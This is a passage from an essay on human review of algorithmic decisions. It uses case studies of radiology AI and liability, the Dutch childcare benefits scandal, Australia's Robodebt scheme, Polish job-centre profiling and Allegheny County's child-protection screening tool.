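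A smartwatch differs from Samuel's scan in that it alerts the wearer directly, before his doctor sees the software's output, and he can take it off. Samuel sees no output and has no say in what software the hospital runs. As with the appeal in the hiring experiment, the verification was only promised, and such a promise can reassure patients without improving their care.

### Requests that a doctor's presence doesn't meet

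Patients also ask for a second opinion, a choice about whether AI is used, and someone who is accountable for mistakes. A hospital could put a doctor in charge of every diagnosis without providing any of these.

A "second opinion" can mean that software checks the doctor, or that another doctor checks a diagnosis made with AI. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 67.9% welcomed AI as a second opinion for doctors, which is the first meaning. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, heard both when they brought together 159 people in Michigan for online discussions lasting five and a half hours. One participant liked the idea of AI as a second opinion. Another said that if a doctor used AI for a diagnosis, they would want a second and third opinion, presumably from other doctors. Samuel would get the first kind if the radiologist read his scan and software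 then looked for anything she had missed, but he would need another radiologist for the second.

If Samuel opted out of AI, his radiologist would work alone. Few patients seem to want this, judging by the 6.6% who preferred doctors without AI, but people can value a choice they don't intend to use. One of the Michigan participants wanted the law to state clearly what rights people have to opt in or out. But opting out would mean missing any bleed that only the software would have found. This trade-off would be hard to explain to a man who has just hit his head, so a hospital that takes the choice seriously would have to offer it before an emergency.

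Patients who ask who is responsible may want compensation, or just someone to talk to. Hou and colleagues combined 25 interview and focus-group studies, covering 528 patients in total, and found that unclear responsibility was a major theme. Patients didn't know whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would be responsible for an error. One American patient said the doctor was responsible because "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." Ryan and colleagues recommend that hospitals name a contact person for questions about AI. This would help Samuel, who will probably never meet the radiologist, but the contact person could explain a mistake and still have no power to compensate him for it.

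Some patients in these studies also wanted to correct wrong information. In American focus groups published in 2021, one participant complained that a medical chart had "very inaccurate" entries, and another wanted to know what the AI was observing so they could correct it. Samuel can't correct a scan, but he may know that his record wrongly says he doesn't take blood thinners, which make bleeding more likely. A radiologist who knew he took them might look again at a faint shadow. He can tell her only if someone shows him the record or asks him.

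Interviews like these can't show how many patients share a worry. But the requests are specific enough for a hospital to act on, and most depend on the patient knowing that software was involved.

### Whether the doctor catches the software's mistakes

Lewis and colleagues mention many studies in which AI equalled or outperformed human experts at reading tissue images. These results are a good reason to use the software, but they don't show how well a doctor will perform with it. Busch and colleagues caution that the benefits for patients are not always clear.

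Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads, 50 of which have a bleed. The software flags 45 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 95 healthy scans. The radiologist, working alone, would find 44 bleeds. She and the software mostly miss different bleeds, and only one is missed by both.

If the doctor reads every scan as carefully as before and accepts every correct flag, she finds 49 bleeds with the software, five more than she would alone. But if she relaxes when there is no flag, she misses the four bleeds that only she would have caught, and the total falls to 45. After 95 false alarms, she may also start dismissing flags too quickly. If she dismisses three correct ones, the total falls to 42, two fewer than she would find without the software.

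Relaxing when there is no flag is a form of automation bias. The habit is easy to acquire because 855 of the 860 unflagged scans are clear. The other five may also be unusually hard to read. *Radiologist burnout* notes that current software struggles with poor images, atypical patterns and rare lesions, and a blurred scan is difficult for a radiologist too.

Doctors sometimes change their minds after seeing AI recommendations, according to research on treatment decisions mentioned in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. As with the police in Durham, a change of mind alone doesn't show automation bias. To measure that bias, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong and compare the doctors' answers with those of doctors who got no advice.

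Whether a radiologist reads the scan before or after seeing the software's flag also affects the result. If she reads the scan first, she forms an opinion without the software's influence, and a flag then gives her a reason to look again at a particular spot. If she sees the flag first, she may only be deciding whether to agree with it. However, reading every scan first prevents the hospital from saving time by reading unflagged scans more quickly.

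Using the software every day could also weaken the skill doctors need to check it. A radiologist who rarely has to find a bleed unaided may get worse at it, and the decline would not show in her results with the software, because the flags would still lead her to most bleeds. A hospital could check for this by comparing how many bleeds she finds without the software before and after a year of using it, as long as the two groups of patients are similar. If the number she found unaided dropped from 44 to 38, she would be less able to catch the software's mistakes, even though the hospital's overall results might look fine.

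When Busch and colleagues asked which errors people would rather have, 46.5% chose software that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, and 36.3% chose software that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. The first choice is understandable for someone who fears a missed cancer, but it makes the radiologist's job harder because it requires a willingness to override the software often. In the example, a radiologist with perfect judgement would dismiss 95 of the 140 flags, or 68%.

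### How jurors judge a dismissed flag

In the United States, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's flag may have to defend that decision before a jury. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react by giving more than 1,300 people a hypothetical case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist more if AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein said that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

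This reaction is partly reasonable, since a doctor who had a warning has less excuse than one who didn't. But jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right, not the 95 false alarms that she correctly dismissed, because those patients had no reason to sue. Jurors also know the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, an article on errors in reading scans, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist could have missed it innocently. A flag has the same effect on jurors, and the software raised it before the harm occurred.

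Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong seems to help the radiologist. In Bernstein's study, people judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. In Samuel's hospital, only 45 of 140 flags are right, so a juror who knew this would expect a competent radiologist to dismiss most of them.

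In a follow-up, the researchers varied how many times the radiologist had looked at a scan before missing a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors thought she was at fault when she had looked only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she had looked twice. She missed the bleed in both versions, but the jurors gave her credit for care, which is roughly what they are supposed to judge under negligence law.

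The case was hypothetical, so the percentages don't predict how often radiologists will lose in court, though they are better evidence of what radiologists have reason to fear.

This fear could make her override the software too rarely. If she thinks a flag is false but reports a possible bleed to protect herself, Samuel spends a night in hospital and has another scan, and he may even be grateful for her caution. She also has a defensive reason to stay silent when she sees a faint sign that the software did not flag. Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when she agreed with the AI than when she disagreed, so she has some protection if she and the software both miss the bleed.

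Fear of liability can also make doctors override AI too often, particularly when it recommends a treatment that differs from standard care. Legal scholars have argued that a doctor who follows such a recommendation is more exposed to liability if the patient is harmed. A doctor who believes them might reject unusual advice even when it suits her patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on this question with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios, in which the AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient then suffered harm.

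Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American experiments suggest the scholars' warning may be wrong about juries, which are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI advice. Their own trial covers legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. These experts might be more familiar with false alarms than jurors are, but they also know the outcome when they judge the case.

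Doctors act on their beliefs about legal liability, even if those beliefs are wrong. A radiologist may accept a false flag from the software because she fears a jury would blame her for overriding it, while a colleague may reject good treatment advice because he fears liability for departing from standard care. The override rate in such cases doesn't show what the doctors thought of the software.

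### Who answers for a missed bleed

Suppose the software flagged Samuel's bleed, but the radiologist dismissed the flag and Samuel suffered brain damage. Like Ruth's loan officer, she is the obvious person to blame, since only her name is on the report. But the hospital may have given her three minutes per scan and shown her the flag before she could form her own opinion. The manufacturer may also have set the software to raise so many false alarms that dismissing them became routine.

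The law has tended to focus on the person who made the final decision. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. Courts had seen less of this software then, so the article is weak evidence of what a judge would do today.

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for a bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither answer includes the hospital, although it often controls the radiologist's time and the order in which she works.

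Doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) have similar worries. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of earlier surveys, found that 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about the lack of accountability for misdiagnosis with AI. The share ranged from 12% in one survey to 85% in another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the views of doctors in general.

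In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) interviewed or sent questionnaires to 20 people in the UK, most of them from minority or marginalised groups. The participants saw responsibility for dealing with harm from medical AI as shared, but placed it mainly with regulators rather than doctors. A regulator could deal with a fault that affects every hospital using the same software, but Samuel would still have to bring a claim against somebody to get compensation.

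The rules give Samuel few rights. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if the radiologist genuinely read his scan. In the United States, Ryan and colleagues found no overarching national law on AI in early 2026. Rules that federal health officials issued in 2023 require developers of predictive decision-support tools to disclose their data sources, intended use and validation, but these disclosures don't cover what happened to Samuel's own scan. Another federal framework, for managing AI risks, is voluntary.

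The FDA's authority also has a gap like the one in Article 22. According to Ryan and colleagues, it covers only AI tools that are part of medical devices or that make treatment decisions without human oversight. Software that reads CT scans will often count as a device, but a program that reads Samuel's records and suggests a treatment to his doctor may not be covered, because the doctor makes the decision. She would then be the main safeguard against its errors, and no regulator would have tested it first. The patients in Zhu and colleagues' experiment trusted a device most when it was labeled as approved by a regulator, and a program like this might not have that approval.

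## Benefit claimants in the Netherlands and Australia

Dutch officials who checked benefit claims in the 2010s had less to go on than a radiologist, who can compare the software's flag with the scan. Their software picked claims for them to examine without giving a reason. The Australian government sent people on benefits demands for repayment with almost no checking by staff. Both cases led to public inquiries and large compensation payments, but they went wrong in different ways. Dutch officials made every decision themselves and applied very harsh rules. In Australia, a formula calculated the debt, and the claimant had to disprove it.

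### How the Dutch software picked claims

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare. The government pays up to 96% for low-income families and about a third for high-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The government pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so even careful parents sometimes have to return money.

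From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits Service, then part of the tax authority, used a "risk classification model" to check claims for childcare and rent benefit. Its developers compared past claims that had turned out to be correct with those that had turned out to be incorrect. The model scored each new claim on several dozen risk factors, giving higher scores to claims that resembled earlier incorrect ones. Low-scoring claims went through automatically. Each month, officials examined the highest-scoring claims before the payments went out.

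One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it scored higher. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that this was discrimination without objective justification.

Officials who opened a selected file could ask the parent for documents, check the claim against the law and leave the benefit unchanged if everything was in order. But Amnesty International, citing the data protection authority's investigation, reports that nobody told them why a claim had a high score. With that information, they could have asked the nursery about a sudden jump in childcare hours, or ignored a score that was based on the parent's citizenship.

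The Benefits Service's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of what happened to these claims, reports that the software selected almost 93,000, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases and left it alone or raised it in the other 30 to 40%. The second figure isn't quite an override rate, because the model only selected claims for review. The result was still a national scandal, even though few of the human checks described so far changed the outcome nearly as often.

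### How a €180 shortfall could become an €11,520 debt

Much of the explanation lies in the rules that officials applied once they had opened a file. In a hypothetical case, Noor has a low income and a nursery bill of €12,000 a year. The government pays 96%, or €11,520, and she has to pay the remaining €480. In a bad month she falls behind, and by the end of the year she has paid only €300.

The nursery has received all but 1.5% of its money, so a proportionate correction would be about €173. However, when a parent had not paid their full contribution, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit and stopped future payments. A late payment or a missing signature on the nursery contract could have the same effect. Noor would owe €11,520. A high earner with the same bill and the same shortfall would owe about €4,000, because he had received a smaller benefit.

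An official could also label Noor a fraudster, even for a small mistake. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without investigating. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. Noor's debt is large because her income is low, so its size is not evidence of intent.

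The Benefits Service counted 3,085 such labels among the roughly 26,000 childcare benefit claims that the model had selected (12%), and 612 among the 67,000 rent benefit claims (just under 1%). The service suggests that the childcare figure may be higher because childcare debts were larger.

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Noor might be able to borrow €180 and send the receipt, but she first has to know that this is the problem. The authority also had a financial reason to be strict, since its fraud detection was supposed to recover enough money to cover its own cost.

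In 2014 the Dutch tax office stopped the childcare benefits of 230 families overnight because of "indications of fraud" and made them repay what they had received. Officials later admitted that only 27 of these cases involved fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). Some parents' debts reached six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, and couples separated under the strain. Most victims came from immigrant backgrounds.

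### How much of this was the model's doing

The Benefits Service tried to answer part of this question by comparing 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had examined for other reasons. If selection by the model led to worse treatment, the first set should show harsher handling, but mostly it did not. Officials telephoned the parent or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Within a year, they put 28 people from the first set and 34 from the second on a fraud register.

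The study has weaknesses. The Benefits Service examined its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the method. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study also covered only procedure, not whether any decision was right, so the results do not rule out that officials treated both groups equally badly.

People whose files the model had selected did fare worse in one respect. Officials could mark a person for "different treatment", which meant that every later change to that person's claim also went to an official. They did this in 233 of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 others.

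The number of victims also suggests that the model played a limited role. It selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the government has recognised as victims of the scandal. By June 2021 the government had already compensated 19,000 parents, so the model can have selected at most 29% of the victims. The rest came to officials' attention in other ways, some of them discriminatory too. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

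I think this is fairly good evidence that the rules caused most of the harm. If the authority had picked files at random, Noor would have owed the same €11,520 once somebody opened hers. But the model still influenced whose files officials examined. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents make small mistakes equally often, and that the model selects 20 of the Dutch parents and 60 of the foreign ones. If officials treat everyone alike and cut benefits in two thirds of the cases they examine, about 13 Dutch parents and 40 foreign parents lose money. This is still discrimination, because the model selects foreign parents more often even though they don't make more mistakes.

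Amnesty International and the Benefits Service disagree about whether selection itself did harm. Amnesty International says selection immediately suspended payments. The Benefits Service says people with a new claim had to wait for their money, while those who had asked to change an existing claim kept receiving the old amount until an official had decided. So even by the government's account, a parent with a new claim could struggle to pay a nursery bill before anyone had found a mistake.

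The files give reason to doubt that the 60 to 70% of benefits that officials cut is a measure of the model's accuracy. In a sample of 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and officials had stopped, 92 parents had received a letter asking for information, and 88 of them had not answered it fully. The law required a reminder before the benefit could stop, but only 6 of the 88 got one. Thirty of the 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded. Many of these "incorrect" claims may therefore have come from people who were entitled to the money but hadn't fully answered a letter. If the developers trained the model on earlier decisions of this kind, it would have become good at finding people who don't answer letters.

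As with the Medicare patients, few people contested the decision. The 93,000 selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. People objected to roughly 6% of the benefit cuts that officials made.

### What the Dutch government paid for, and what it didn't

Going to court did little to help parents, because judges long accepted the agency's strict approach. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld rulings against parents. The chairman of the data protection authority, Aleid Wolfsen, accused the court of discrimination for this, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Even a court that is independent of the agency may give parents no protection if it reads the law in the same way.

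A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, including in the model. Ministries pay such fines with public money, which presumably returns to the treasury, so the fine is mostly symbolic.

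The government promised at least €30,000 in compensation to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. Payments to the first 19,000 parents therefore came to at least €570 million, about 200 times the fine. Another 23,000 parents had come forward by then, and Amnesty International warned that some would wait years. It also objected that a flat amount did not reflect individual losses or specifically compensate parents for discrimination.

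A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, spread the blame more widely. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, legislators had left the agencies little room for leniency, officials had treated warning signs as proof of suspicion, and judges had let harsh results stand. The Benefits Service's own figures fit this explanation better than one that mainly blames the algorithm.

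In December 2024 the Dutch government had still not decided whether the model's use was by itself grounds for compensation. It was also running its second trial of a new model for selecting rent benefit claims. The Benefits Service said that an official must always examine the claims a model selects, which was also true of the old model. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

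### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used a computer to repeat a simple calculation hundreds of thousands of times, without risk scores or machine learning. The government used it to recover debts with "little to no human oversight", in the words of TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and left claimants to find the mistakes.

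Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office gave the Department of Human Services their total earnings for a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She lawfully claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each. Assume a simplified rule under which she gets A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

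| Each fortnight on benefits | Mia's real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850, although Mia owes nothing. The mistake is to assume that she earned money evenly throughout the year. The input figures and the arithmetic are correct.

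Averaging would give the right answer for somebody with a steady wage, but people often claim benefits because their income has changed. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that", he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

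Having an employee check the result would not have been enough. An employee who saw only the A$26,000 and Mia's reports of zero would have reached the same A$5,850. The employee would also have needed her payslips or an answer from her employer. Under the EDPS's approach, an official would deal with conflicting income records, whereas Robodebt left them to the claimant.

### Having to disprove a debt

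Mia would have received a request to explain the difference between the two income figures. If she hadn't given enough information, the department would have decided that she owed the money. People in her position often needed bank statements and payslips going back several years to defend themselves, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had the legal power to obtain these documents itself.

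APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the inquiry, notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might therefore need payslips from a café job six years earlier, and the café might have closed. An agency that has to prove a debt drops the case when the evidence has gone, but here the missing evidence counted against the claimant, so the oldest debts were the hardest to challenge, whether or not they were real. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called its use of averaging "essentially unfair" and criticised the burden on recipients, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

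Dutch parents and Australian claimants both had to prove their innocence. The Australians could at least work out that they needed old payslips, whereas Dutch parents might have had the right document without knowing they needed it.

People who ignored the letter also lost money, because the government deducted it from later benefits, kept their tax refunds and took funds from their bank accounts. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, says in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100, and nearly nine in ten of these people lost some money before the scheme ended.

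The demands also frightened and humiliated people. A judge said in 2021 that many felt shame at being wrongly branded "welfare cheats" and that some had taken their own lives (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021). The inquiry found at least three known suicides. Felicity Button, one of the claimants, spoke of "irreparable mental health issues" and of people who had divorced or gone bankrupt. Some may well have paid debts they didn't owe just to stop the letters, and a department that looked only at its collections would have counted those payments as successes.

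Claimants who appealed could win. The tribunal for social security appeals rejected averaging in numerous decisions, but the government kept using it. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the department evidently did not treat it as a reason to re-examine other people's debts.

### Ministers, officials and a warning left out

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers were advised in a February 2015 memo that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February and agreed that officials should develop the idea.

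By early March the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. It also falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission found the proposal misleading, according to the Law Society Journal. Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

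Human checks on individual debts could not have fixed this, because the debts were unlawful even when staff followed the instructions perfectly. The decisive check would have been for a minister or senior official to ask, before the launch, what had happened to the legal advice. The scheme was also under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

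Claimants began a class action in November 2019. Their first settlement, in June 2021, brought them about A$112 million on top of refunds. The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023, made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used these documents to challenge the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which means roughly that officials knowingly or recklessly broke the law and knew that people would probably suffer as a result.

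The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Beach called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration" and criticised ministers as well as public servants. Because the parties settled, there was no trial over what five senior officials had known. According to the Mansfield Courier, the National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people referred by the inquiry before the court approved the settlement. In The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, complained that the people who designed and authorised Robodebt had not been held accountable for it.

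### What Robodebt cost, and who gets the money

News reports usually give the total cost of redress as A$2.4 billion. The figure combines quite different things.

| Part of the total | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts that the government cancelled before collecting them | about 1,012 |
| Money collected and refunded | about 751 |
| First settlement, 2021 | about 112 |
| Compensation, 2026 | 475 |
| Legal and administrative costs, 2026 | up to 73.5 |

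The government gave up about A$1 billion that it was never owed and never received, and it returned another A$751 million that belonged to other people. The remaining A$660 million or so is new spending, which taxpayers will cover. That is still a large cost for a scheme meant to save money, and it doesn't include the inquiry, which had a budget of about A$30 million.

Under the new settlement, most people from whom the government wrongly took money can receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. People who want more can ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, for example. Relatives who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt contributed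 can also claim. All of these claims except the fixed A$1,750 need evidence, so people who have lost their records are again at a disadvantage.

People had to register for compensation, just as they have to file an appeal, and any money left over goes back to the government. If all 381,000 people who had lost money to the scheme took A$1,750, the cost would be about A$667 million, more than the A$475 million available. Yet Beach expected the fund to cover individual claims almost in full. This suggests that many people never registered, although some of the 381,000 qualify only for the smaller payment.

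Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The government is also changing the law so that the money doesn't count as income, which could reduce people's benefits. The court expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. Someone who received a demand in late 2016 could therefore wait nearly twelve years for compensation.

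### Poland's job counsellors

Polish job centres used a third arrangement between 2014 and 2019, in which software proposed a decision and an employee could change it. The software sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". About a third ended up in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most training and other support.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors overrode the software in 0.58% of all cases, although 49.3% of them had changed a profile at least once. There were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, so the override rate works out to between one and two cases per counsellor. A typical counsellor knew how to override the software but hardly ever did. Child-protection caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast,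 did depart from their software's scores.

The Polish system made it inconvenient and slightly risky for counsellors to disagree with a profile. They could accept a profile without explanation, but changing one required a written justification, which took time and which the ministry could check later. The software also displayed a warning in green that it recorded all such changes.

The interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Some of the unemployed didn't know they were being assessed. One man told the researchers that the counsellor had just started asking questions, and that he had never heard what profile he got. The official advice was to hide the questionnaire and its possible answers so that nobody could manipulate the result. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile.

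In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. Job centres stopped using it in 2019, according to GISWatch.

The 0.58% understates how much influence the counsellors had. They chose the fixed answer that best matched what a person had told them, and the score depended on that choice. "Homeless" was not among the listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" when employers wanted a home address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in the lowest profile whatever the score. A counsellor who picked answers to get a particular result did not need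 to override the profile, so the ministry's log of changed profiles would not have shown the counsellor's influence.

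## Families screened for child protection in Allegheny County

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, overrode their software far more often than the Polish job counsellors did. In the software's first years, they rejected between a fifth and a third of its strongest recommendations. The county has also given outside researchers its data and let them watch staff at work, so there is unusually good evidence about what human review does there, though much less about what families can do when that review fails.

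### From a phone call to a visit

In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls the county's hotline because Carla's eight-year-old son has come to school hungry and in dirty clothes three days in a row. If the teacher had reported physical or sexual abuse, state law would require an investigation. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect and similar risks, which make up about four fifths of all reports.

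A call screener takes down the teacher's account, checks it against official records and looks up everyone in the household in a county database, which covers earlier child-protection reports, court cases, time in jail and contact with other county services. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20 and shows her only the highest. If Carla's son scores 9 and his teenage sister scores 16, the screener sees 16. She makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate.

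For some families, the screen shows a default decision instead of a number. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the county, regularly do, though it doesn't say how often.

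If the supervisor sends the report on, an investigator visits Carla's home, talks to relatives and teachers, and may collect medical records. The investigator never sees the score, which is sensible because a high score could influence every later decision about the family. The investigation must end within 60 days. The county can then close the matter, offer or require services, or in serious cases ask a court to remove the children.

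### What the score predicts

A score of 16 ranks the estimated chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order a child's removal from Carla's home within two years. It doesn't mean that she is neglecting her children.

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. But a child can be harmed and not removed from home, because nobody reports the harm. Removal also depends partly on what caseworkers recommend. If they were too quick to recommend removing children from certain kinds of family in the past, a model trained on those cases would give similar families high scores today.

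The first version, introduced in August 2016, also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, such as a neighbour with a grudge reporting a family repeatedly. The second version, introduced in late 2018, stopped using public assistance records and added birth records. Version 3 followed in 2019 and was still the latest when Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) wrote *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The county's web page describes the tool as in use but doesn't name a version. Most of the research on how workers respond to the scores is about the first version.

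### A fault that produced wrong scores

Between August 2016 and December 2017, some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. The software looked up facts about each family in the county's databases, and some of these searches wrongly returned zero. For example, a father with a jail record could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

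De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, because deliberately showing false scores to people deciding about real children would have been unethical. They recalculated what each score should have been, then compared families who had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated these families equally often.

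The screen showed workers the wrong score for some families. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score was high enough to require an investigation by default, the error seems to have made no difference, as workers investigated these families about as often even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

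Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The first version labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", though a supervisor could still decide against an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they resisted the error to some extent. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that workers corrected for overestimates, and they apparently treated a family whose score the fault had raised to 13 like any other family with a 13.

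Workers were good at catching the underestimates, which are the more serious error for a child in danger. Carla would care more about the overestimates.

The study can't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the software. They may have kept judging reports by the call and the records, as they had before 2016, which would have produced much the same result. But they did not ignore the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but the mix of families changed. Among families whose correct score would have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

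Even a "correct" score, meaning the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, can be a poor guide to what is happening in a particular home. Investigators never saw the scores, so their decisions provide a partial check. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners had apparently picked up on a real need.

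De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the good results. Workers could still open the original records, which were accurate even when the software misread them, and they had learned to screen calls without a score. In Gaube and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, they had the information and the knowledge. The second reason may now apply to fewer workers. A screener who joined the office in 2020, for example, has never worked there without the tool, and nobody has repeated the study with such screeners.

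### Black and white children

Black people make up about 13% of the county's population, but around half of all reports involve a Black child. If the tool treats Black families more harshly, a worker's override could correct that, or the worker's own prejudice could make it worse.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with those the software would have made alone. Under the hypothetical software-only policy, the county would investigate every family that scores 15 or more and no others. The county says it never lets the tool decide alone, though critics fear that it might one day do so to save money.

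After the county sent the researchers better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. The table uses the corrected figures. Its third row shows the results under a stricter hypothetical policy, in which the county would investigate only families with the mandatory label.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
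|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
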